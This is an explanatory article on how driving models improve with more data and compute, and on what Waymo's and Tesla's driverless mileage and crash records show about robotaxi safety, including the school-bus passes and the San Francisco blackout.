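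The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of training examples in proportion to C^0.44, where C is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, the best model would therefore be about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data for its size. The team suspects this is partly because so much driving is uneventful, so a model must train on many examples to learn the less common maneuvers.

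The team then let the models drive in simulation and counted a scenario as a failure if the car caused a collision or made far more or far less progress than the human driver had. As computation increased, failures fell along a power law toward a constant. This is the best published evidence that a policy trained by imitation keeps driving better as developers scale it up.

Baniodeh and colleagues plotted failures against computation, and model size and the number of examples grew together, so their results do not show what more driving data would achieve by itself. Their computing budgets span only a little more than a factor of 100, whereas the best-known scaling law for language models holds over a factor of ten million. They warn that this range is too short to establish a power law for driving performance, and a parabola fit their distance errors better than a power law did.

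A smaller experiment suggests that a fleet collects more useful data than its mileage indicates. The team trained models only on the movements of other road users and tested them on the self-driving car's path. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of driving by Waymo's staff. Waymo's cars recorded all the observed driving, however, so the two kinds of data were more alike than they would be for a company using outside recordings.

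### What Waymo's constant could mean

Part of the training loss is a constant that more data cannot reduce. If half of human drivers take a certain gap and half wait for the next one, even a perfect model can only give each choice a probability of 50 percent, so its average loss is log 2, or about 0.69. This loss doesn't mean that the model drives badly.

Baniodeh and colleagues do not know how much of their constant comes from unpredictable human choices. They mainly suspect three other causes: limited dataset size, overlap between training examples, and information lost from the perception system. Developers could change all three, which might lower the constant.

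The constant for closed-loop failures is also ambiguous, because some of the remaining failures could be acceptable driving. For example, a car that safely waits for a later gap may make much less progress than the recorded driver, and so count as a failure. The constant is therefore not necessarily a minimum crash rate.

### NVIDIA's extrapolation

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a network on 16 hours of driving recordings, then on 32, and so on up to 8,192 hours from more than ten countries. The network used one front camera image, the car's current motion and an instruction such as an upcoming turn to plan a path for the next three seconds. The main measure was the final position error, the distance between the planned and actual positions after those three seconds.

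This error was 0.936 meters with 4,096 hours of training data and 0.912 meters with 8,192, so the last doubling reduced it by 2.6 percent. The team fitted the curve

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × x^(−0.396),

where x is the number of hours and an error of 1 is the network's error after 16 hours of data. At 8,192 hours, the second term is 0.038 and the total is 0.581. Unlimited data would eliminate the second term, but that would cut the error by only 0.038/0.581, or about 6.6 percent.

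| Further cut in final position error | In centimeters | Additional driving needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | About 4,000 hours |
| 3% | 2.7 | About 29,000 hours |
| 5% | 4.6 | About 273,000 hours |
| 6.6% | 6.0 | Unlimited |

If Tesla's fleet really generates 500 years of driving a day, it drives 273,000 hours in about an hour and a half. Tesla could therefore collect the hours easily, but a network like this one would gain very little from them.

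Extrapolations of this kind have underestimated how much data is needed. When Naumann and colleagues fitted the curve only to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that the network would reach an error of 0.912 meters with 4,793 hours of data, but it took 8,192. For turns, a similar formula predicted 2,789 hours, and the actual figure was again 8,192. The data requirements could therefore be higher than those in the table.

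The estimated floor also depends heavily on the number of measurements. The fitted floor was zero with the five smallest datasets, 0.81 meters with eight, and about 0.85 meters with all ten. A fit made at 256 hours would have suggested that more data could eliminate the error.

### A larger network with less data

The NVIDIA team suspected that the network was too small to make use of more data. They replaced its image encoder with a larger one, which increased the whole model from 18.4 to 31.5 million parameters. The larger model needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller one's results with 8,192, and only 1,815 hours to match them on lane changes. It also improved faster than the smaller model when more data was added to already large datasets. The floor of 0.543 is therefore partly due to the smaller network and is not a limit on what a model can learn from driving data.

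Adding two side cameras barely changed the average error, because about 92 percent of the selected data was ordinary lane keeping. But in a comparison using 512 hours of data, the cameras reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4 to 5 percent.

What a model has to predict during training can matter even more. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveVLA-W0*, compared models that learned only to reproduce the driver's path with models that also learned to predict camera images. They tested two designs, one that turns images into discrete tokens and one that uses continuous features. The table shows the average distance from the human path in 100 challenging scenarios:

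| Image format and training task | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, path only | 2.85 m | 1.54 m | 1.48 m |
| Tokens, path and images | 2.75 m | 1.60 m | 1.06 m |
| Features, path only | 3.15 m | 1.42 m | 1.11 m |
| Features, path and images | 2.53 m | 1.34 m | 1.06 m |

The path-only model that used tokens hardly improved when the dataset grew from 700,000 to 70 million frames. When it also had to predict images, its error fell by a third. A path consists of a few numbers, while an image gives the model much more to learn from at each moment of driving. But the path-only model that used continuous features kept improving, so training on paths alone does not always lead to a plateau. Image prediction lowered that model's distance error by only 4 percent at the largest scale, though it lowered the collision rate by 16 percent.

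More data affects other parts of a driving system differently. *STELLAR* (2026) found diminishing returns from more data in models that detect objects. It attributes them to imperfect automatic labels and to the repetitiveness of driving data, even across separate recordings. By contrast, *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) found consistent power laws for models that generate driving videos. This result is weak evidence about driving errors, because a model can get better at producing realistic video without getting better at choosing when to turn.

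### Why the closed-loop results disagree

In simulation, the NVIDIA policy stopped improving once it had 256 hours of training data, although its open-loop error continued to fall up to 8,192 hours. It drove about one kilometer on average, or 36 seconds at 100 kilometers per hour, before leaving the drivable area. Enlarging the planning module did not help, and neither did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's.

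A third study's result falls between NVIDIA's and Waymo's. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a project with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) used up to 4 million recorded demonstrations, about 30,000 hours of driving. The open-loop error fell in proportion to X^(−0.188), where X is the number of demonstrations, so halving the error would take about 40 times the data. In the theory of effective dimension, this exponent corresponds to about eleven dimensions if the right answer varies smoothly. Closed-loop scores followed no power law. Navigation and efficiency improved steadily, gains in safety and comfort slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, and compliance with traffic rules rose unevenly.

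| | Waymo | NVIDIA | Li Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Objects, maps and traffic lights | One front camera | Cameras and lidar |
| What increased | Model size and examples together | Hours of driving | Demonstrations |
| Closed-loop test | Varied 30-second scenarios | Two highway scenarios with little traffic | 100 reconstructed scenes |
| Measure | Collisions and unusual progress | Distance before leaving the drivable area | Weighted score for five qualities |
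| Result | Failures kept falling | No gain after 256 hours | Uneven gains |

Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found a mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results because they compared models with different designs. Design differences cannot explain NVIDIA's plateau, which occurred as a single design was trained on more data.

The difference in inputs is a more likely cause. NVIDIA's policy learned from real camera images but drove using simulated ones, and it received no information about the preceding seconds. Waymo's models received the same kind of input in training and in simulation, including five seconds of history. Waymo's software could also choose from 128 candidate paths at each step, whereas NVIDIA's network produced only one.

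The tests also measure different abilities. On a nearly empty highway, a policy mainly has to stay in its lane, and more recordings of people staying in their lanes may do little to reduce covariate shift and the accumulating errors it causes. Waymo's scenarios ended after 30 seconds, and NVIDIA's policy, driving at 100 kilometers per hour, would stay on the road only slightly longer than that. Waymo's definition of failure also partly measures similarity to human driving, the goal of imitation learning.

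Given these differences, the two results could both be right. Waymo's result shows that scaling can improve closed-loop performance, but NVIDIA's shows that a falling open-loop error does not guarantee such gains. No team has yet isolated the cause of the discrepancy by testing one policy with both kinds of input and both definitions of failure.

### Adding rare scenarios

Developers can also change what is in a dataset without making it larger. Zheng and colleagues sorted 2 million demonstrations into 23 types of scenario and chose two in which their model performed poorly. They added examples of these two types while keeping the total size of the dataset constant:

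| Scenario | Examples | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change onto a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road from a side road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

About 17,000 additional examples cut the error for the lane change by 33 percent. Under the study's power law, cutting the overall error by the same percentage would take more than eight times the complete dataset, or roughly 15 million additional demonstrations. The comparison is rough because the power law describes an average over all scenarios and may not apply to the lane change. It still suggests thousands of well-chosen examples can reduce error more than millions of ordinary ones. The measurements are open-loop, though, so they do not show that the car would make these maneuvers more safely.

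The study also supports the idea that a policy can combine skills it learned separately. Zheng and colleagues removed every example of passing an obstacle at highway speed, but kept examples of fast driving and of passing obstacles slowly. With 50,000 demonstrations, the model did worse on the missing scenario than on similar ones, but with 2 million it did better than on some that were in its training data. There was a similar but smaller improvement for waiting to turn. Larger datasets can therefore help even with situations they do not contain, at least when they cover the component skills.

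### Choosing clips by their expected benefit

Zheng and colleagues picked their scenarios by hand. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, automated the choice with a method called MOSAIC:

1. Software divides the available clips into groups, for example by city, and ranks the clips within each group.
2. Short training runs measure how much the policy improves with more clips from each group.
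3. For each group i, the software fits the curve aᵢ(1 − e^(−n/τᵢ)), where n is the number of clips added, aᵢ the greatest possible improvement and τᵢ how slowly the group's benefit runs out.
4. It repeatedly adds a clip from whichever group promises the largest gain at that point.

With four cities, the method first chose clips from Boston and Singapore, which gave the largest early gains. It then took mostly clips from Pittsburgh, where the benefits lasted longer. Clips from Las Vegas came last and contributed least.

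A driving policy trained on 1,000 ten-second clips scored 72.0 on a NAVSIM benchmark that measures compliance with driving rules. Adding 4,000 randomly chosen clips raised the score to 80.4, while adding 4,000 clips chosen by the MOSAIC method raised it to 84.3. MOSAIC needed only about 720 added clips to match the score from random selection, 82 percent fewer. On a collection that already focused on difficult driving, it matched the result of training on all available clips with 42 percent fewer added clips.

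A simpler method, which picks clips that differ as much as possible from one another, also saved 75 percent in the first experiment. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding repetition, with a smaller improvement from the fitted curves. But choosing the clips for which the model's predictions were least certain gave a score of 73.5, well below random selection.

These experiments are very small by industry standards. The full pool in the first experiment contained less than 90 hours of driving, and 720 clips amount to two hours. The method also assumes that each group of clips improves the policy independently of the others. If a policy needs clips from both Boston and Singapore to learn a skill, separate curves for each group will not show this. Still, the results help explain why adding hours without selecting them, as NVIDIA did, produces such small gains.

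### Rare events with generated camera views

Selection works only if the pool contains the right clips. Dashcams record many unusual events, but they use one camera, and a driving policy may need several. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) therefore uses a video model to generate the missing side and rear views from front-camera recordings of real rare events.

They fine-tuned NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 with the results and tested it in reconstructed scenes with work zones, cyclists, unusual vehicles and complex intersections:

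| Additional training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random trajectories | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random trajectories and rare events with generated views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random trajectories and rare events with real views | 0.764 | 0% |

Generated views worked almost as well as real ones, which is encouraging for developers who want to use dashcam footage. But 85 percent of the improvement in score came from the 10,000 random trajectories. The collision rates in the table are consistent with only 17 or 18 cases each, so the last improvement, from 11.1 percent to zero, may represent just two collisions. The versions trained on rare events also had more training data, so the table does not show how much of the difference comes from the rarity of the events.

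Adding more data on rare situations did not always help. When Liu and colleagues added Waymo recordings, again with generated views, the score for unusual vehicles rose from 0.717 to 0.765, but the score for complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699. They attribute the drop to the fact that Waymo's recordings contain few intersections where people or cones direct traffic, which are common in the NVIDIA data.

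Fully simulated variations can improve driving models even when real data is plentiful. In *SimScale* (2025), adding simulated data to 10,000 real scenes raised two models' benchmark scores by 22.4 and 12.1 percent. The gains did not noticeably shrink as the number of real scenes grew to 100,000 and the simulated data grew in proportion. But the survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that a generator can keep producing a narrow set of hazards, and that researchers have no standard way to measure how many kinds of rare situation it covers.

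### Whether prediction and planning improve together

A policy can improve its average score by learning to follow the lane and the car ahead, without learning to anticipate danger. To distinguish these two kinds of learning, Jeon, Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict other vehicles' future positions from a policy's internal activity (*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, 2026). If a probe predicts better from this activity than from the policy's raw input, the policy has computed something useful about where those vehicles are going.

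A policy trained by imitation got better at predicting other vehicles until the dataset reached about 10,000 scenes, and its closed-loop driving leveled off after about 20,000. Since each scene lasts nine seconds, 20,000 scenes are only 50 hours of driving. Prediction and driving improved roughly together. With reinforcement learning, driving kept improving while the policy's advantage in predicting other vehicles shrank, so better driving scores do not necessarily mean better prediction.

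With more data, the imitation-trained policy became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but it still had trouble distinguishing nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away. In the simulated collisions, the probes registered the other vehicle strongly only in the last ten steps (one second) before impact, which is often too late to avoid a crash.

The team also removed all other vehicles from the scenes. The policies then left the road more often, even though driving should have been easier, which suggests that they had partly used traffic as a cue for where to drive. The effect weakened with more data but did not disappear.

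Jeon and colleagues tested whether predictions influence plans by altering the policies' internal predictions. In most cases they made another vehicle appear to move into the car's path, and in the rest they corrected a wrong prediction. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation-trained policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for a larger prediction model. These policies can therefore often use a better prediction when they have one, and training that rewards recognizing dangerous vehicles earlier might help more than additional training on ordinary driving.

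### Average error and rare failures

Safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03 percent of driving time, according to *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026). If a policy's position error is one meter in ordinary driving and ten meters in these interactions, the interactions contribute about 3 millimeters to the average error. Eliminating their errors would lower the average by 0.3 percent, which is less than the 1 percent reduction that NVIDIA's network would need 4,000 more hours of driving data to achieve. The average could also fall by several percent without any change in the errors during these interactions. Naumann and colleagues did not analyze rare cases separately, so their curve doesn't show how quickly errors in those cases fall.

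Policies with excellent average scores can fail badly in tests that concentrate on hazards. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda et al., 2026) added 100 scenarios with work zones, jaywalkers and hidden road users to the simulated benchmark Bench2Drive. One leading policy's driving score fell from 94.70 to 39.95, and another's fell from 85.07 to 41.00. The failures included running red lights and braking late or not at all for pedestrians. These hazards are common on real roads, so the original benchmark had missed fairly basic weaknesses. More examples of such hazards in training might correct many of the failures, but the study did not vary the amount of training data.

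Developers can also measure serious failures separately and train against them. *DriveSafer* (2026) added safety terms to the training and guided the policy's choice of path while driving, which cut the number of NAVSIM scenes with a score of zero by 48 percent. The value of such a change can be hard to see in an average score. If 4 percent of scenes score zero and the others average 94 points, halving the number of zeros raises the overall score from 90.2 to 92.1. A policy could gain the same two points by driving a little more smoothly or making slightly better progress in ordinary traffic, without reducing its serious failures.

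## What driverless miles show about safety with incomplete data

A car can be safe on average even if its training left gaps, because unfamiliar conditions make up only part of its driving. Let q be the share of miles in conditions the policy never learned to handle, r its crash rate in familiar conditions and R its rate in unfamiliar ones. Then

overall crash rate = (1 − q) r + q R.

If a driverless car has 82 percent fewer crashes than people in familiar conditions, and 1 percent of its miles are unfamiliar, it could crash 82 times as often as people in those unfamiliar miles and still match their overall crash rate. Engineers can therefore show that a fleet is safe overall without knowing what its training lacked, but a fleet with a good overall record can still drive very poorly in rare conditions.

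### How many miles it takes

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, calculated in 2016 how far a fleet must drive to demonstrate its safety. Let f be the number of fatal crashes per mile. If crashes occur independently, the chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−fn).

A clean record rules out the rate f with 95 percent confidence if a fleet with that rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of such a record. Setting e^(−fn) to 0.05 gives fn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

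n = 3 / f.

Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet would need about 16 months at its spring 2026 pace.

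Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. Suppose a fleet's death rate per mile is 20 percent lower than that of human drivers. Over a distance in which human drivers would have N deaths, the fleet should have 0.8N, but chance typically moves the count by about √(0.8N). For 95 percent confidence, the difference of 0.2N has to be about 1.64 times this variation, which makes N about 54 and the distance about 5 billion miles. Even then, chance would hide the improvement half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it requires an N of about 124, or 11 billion miles.

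Fewer miles are needed if the outcome is more common or the improvement is larger. Waymo reports that at an earlier stage of its service, its cars had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 117. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference of that size.

All these calculations treat f as fixed, but developers keep changing the software. Miles driven with an old version are evidence about a new one only to the extent that the two behave alike, and an update that fixes one maneuver can make another worse. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria that the company applies before it releases safety-relevant updates, enters new service areas or introduces new vehicles, so it does not rely on past mileage alone.

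Crash counts can reveal a bad update only if the crashes are common enough. Waymo drove 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At its average rate, it would have about 34 crashes with an injury over that distance. If a new version raised the rate by half, there would be about 51, and engineers would probably notice within the quarter. Crashes with a serious injury occur only about once every two quarters. If a new version tripled that rate, there would be one or two in a quarter, which could easily be chance.

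### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's safety data hub counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. If the fleet has kept up its spring pace of 3.9 million miles a week, the total passed 350 million by early December. The table compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault:

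| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its crashes using the reports that federal rules require. The crash rates for human drivers come from police records and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the human rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. For injuries, it also raises the human rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes not reported to the police.

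The 95 percent reduction in serious injuries is based on three crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. Because chance can strongly affect such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent.

The reductions vary greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, the category that would normally include a misjudged left turn, compared with an expected 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. A car has less control over being hit from behind than over its own turns, although it can contribute to a rear-end crash by braking for no good reason.

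### What the critics dispute

In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative rejects the claim that robotaxis have already proved safer. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Comparing equivalent trips matters because Waymo's percentages depend heavily on the human crash rate it chooses for comparison.

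Waymo's percentage reduction in injury crashes depends partly on how often human drivers crash in the same city. Its injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. But the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the reduction is larger in San Francisco, at 90 percent compared with 71 percent. If San Francisco's drivers crashed as rarely as Phoenix's, Waymo's reduction there would be 66 percent.

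An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, ranks the cities differently. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the reductions as 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as a less favorable exception. The study supports Waymo's claim of fewer crashes overall, but the size of the benefit in any one city remains uncertain.

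Other possible biases seem too small to reverse the result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury crash rate, since they have nobody inside to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. However, an airbag can deploy without anyone being hurt, and airbag deployments fell by the same 82 percent as injury crashes.

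Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its cities also have little snow, so the comparison leaves out snowy roads for both robotaxis and human drivers. The human crash rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is the right standard for judging whether robotaxis make today's roads safer, but it is easier to beat than the rate for sober, attentive drivers.

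For deaths, the record is still too short. At least two people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco, a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a light, one of them an empty Waymo, and in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind and another vehicle then struck the rider. Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores fault. With two fatal crashes, it requires about 578 million miles instead of 275 million. (This is somewhat harsh on Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, while a crash between two cars counts against both.)

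Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, considers Waymo's claims overstated and expects that it will take years to establish the overall effect on safety. In an exchange about school buses, a reader of his newsletter asked whether robotaxis that were much safer overall but worse in a few rare cases would be a good trade. Koopman replied that in practice the public will judge robotaxis incident by incident, particularly when they endanger children.

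### Passing stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo stop beside such a bus and then drive around its front while children were getting off. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the car could not see the lights or the stop arm from there. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October. The Austin school district then reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year.

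Waymo's cars had surely encountered many school buses before, but the unusual viewing angle in Atlanta made the situation unfamiliar. A human driver who sees children getting off a school bus can infer that its lights are probably flashing, even when the lights are out of view.

Waymo updated its software by November 17. In December it recalled 3,067 cars, which meant registering the update with NHTSA. The district reported that Waymo cars passed more stopped school buses after the update. It had asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children, but Waymo declined. The district also brought buses to a parking lot so that Waymo could collect data on their lights and stop arms.

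The violations continued into January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. Its preliminary report describes a car that correctly stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

Waymo said that none of the passes led to a collision, so they do not appear in its crash comparison. Even a much more dangerous fault of this kind could go unnoticed in that comparison. Suppose cars meet a stopped school bus in one mile out of 10,000. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would then include about 27,000 such miles, in which human drivers would have 0.1 injury crashes at their usual rate. A robotaxi ten times as dangerous as a person around school buses would have had about one injury crash over the same distance.

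The Austin case also shows that a known gap can be hard to close. Waymo needed more than one attempt, even though engineers could identify the hazard, the rule was clear, and the district's bus cameras recorded the violations.

### Dark traffic lights and remote help

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on and blocked traffic. The company suspended service that evening, had its cars pull over, and returned them to depots in groups. Service resumed the next day.

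The cars' software was already designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said the cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars stayed stopped in the road until they got a response. Having so many dark lights at once was new, and no recording from a single car could have contained it.

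Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. It later said it would adapt them to the fleet's current size and give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures.

This kind of help is called remote assistance. The standard that defines levels of driving automation distinguishes it from remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. Waymo's staff can look through the car's cameras, suggest a path and give it information it requests, such as whether a lane is closed. The car still drives itself and can reject a suggestion.

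There are few figures on how often cars need help. In 2023, the chief executive of Cruise, a General Motors robotaxi company that has since closed, said its cars were getting remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for about 3,000 cars. If each assistant helps one car at a time, at most 2.3 percent of the fleet can get help at once. That is enough if cars need help independently of each other. But if a power cut made 400 cars request help at once and each request took a minute to answer, the last car would wait almost six minutes. Meanwhile, the cars helped before it would reach more dark traffic lights and request help again.

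Stopping and asking for help is a sensible response to an unfamiliar situation when one car does it on a quiet street, but it can be dangerous elsewhere. In March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, The Verge Today reports. Companies must report collisions to the federal government, but such delays rarely appear in that data, so Waymo's crash statistics don't account for the risk from these stops.

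Tesla's remote staff can also drive the car. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, identifies five crashes in federal reports in which a remote driver was at the controls. In four of them, the robotaxi had stopped or could not continue on its own before the person took over. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports by Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. A remote driver who takes over has to use a video link to handle the situations that the software could not.

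### Tesla's move from supervised to driverless service

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each. The cars had 14 crashes in roughly the first eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026.

Tesla's driverless mileage has grown quickly since then, passing 1 million by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Its best week up to mid-October added 558,000 miles, about a seventh of Waymo's weekly average in the spring (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

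On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this includes miles with a safety monitor or testing before paid rides began. Tesla's first safety report on the driverless service put the total at 4.99 million kilometers (3.1 million miles) by October 18, according to a machine-written brief, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). For all 10 million miles to be driverless, the fleet would have had to average more than a million a week after October 18, nearly twice its previous weekly record. Fast growth makes that possible, but the total probably includes some supervised miles.

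Tesla's early safety claims rested on very little driving. In July, Elluswamy cited "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 driverless miles. The website Live in the Future used published crash rates to calculate that a human driver would have had a 35 percent chance of the same result. Tesla needed nearly three times as many miles for 95 percent confidence, by the same formula that gives 275 million miles for deaths. The claim also covered only "notable" incidents, and Motorhead counted three driverless crashes a month from May to July in the federal reports.

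By October the evidence was stronger. According to the DoNews brief, Tesla reported no injuries and no airbag deployments, compared with the nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments it would have expected from human drivers. Motorhead's count through September includes a driverless crash that sent someone to the hospital, which conflicts with Tesla's report of no injuries. But even one injury crash would be well below nine. If the driverless cars were only as safe as human drivers, one or fewer injury crashes would happen by chance about once in 800 cases.

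The comparison still favors Tesla in some ways. Its service ran only from 6 a.m. to midnight, which avoided some of the most dangerous hours, and remote drivers handled some of the difficult moments. We can also learn almost nothing about serious injuries from three million miles, because human drivers in Austin would have at most about one serious-injury crash in that distance.

Motorhead concludes from the same federal reports that Tesla's robotaxis are less safe than human drivers. It counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million. But companies have to report many minor collisions that human drivers never report to the police. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Tesla's 24 crashes are therefore a reason to examine its cars closely, but they do not show that its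 cars crash more often than human drivers do.

### Whether supervised driving is a "false summit"

Waymo argues that a company cannot reach safe driverless operation simply by improving a driver-assistance system, a path it calls a "false summit". In Waymo's view, a system matures only when it is solely responsible for driving, because a human supervisor may compensate for it in new situations without anyone noticing.

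A simple calculation supports part of this argument. In supervised driving,

crash rate = rate of dangerous mistakes × share the driver fails to correct.

If every 10,000 miles the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash, and the driver corrects 99 percent of these mistakes, the car crashes once every million miles. Without the driver it would crash a hundred times as often, so the crash rate with a driver makes the software look much safer than it is. Developers can use takeovers to estimate the rate of dangerous mistakes, but they have to judge which takeovers prevented a crash. They also cannot observe what the car would have done next without a driver. It might have stopped in the wrong place or asked for help.

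Supervised miles can be good training data, even though they are poor evidence of driverless safety. Tesla has moved from a supervised product to driverless service, and Waymo tests new vehicles with specialists on board before running them without specialists. Both companies therefore use supervision as a stage before driverless operation, but they disagree about how much a company can learn from it.

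The accident record cannot isolate the effect of this choice, because Waymo and Tesla also differ in their sensors, maps, onboard checks, remote staff and service areas. If Waymo's cars turned out to be safer, the reason could be its lidar or its years of driverless experience.

The fairest comparison is in Austin, where both companies operate. Waymo had driven 21 million miles there by June without a crash that caused a serious injury. Human drivers in the same areas have about 0.17 such crashes per million miles, so Tesla would need about 18 million driverless miles without one to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower than theirs. At 558,000 miles a week, Tesla would take a little over seven months to drive that far. It would need roughly another 270 million miles without such a crash to show that it matches Waymo's overall rate of three in 271.3 million miles.
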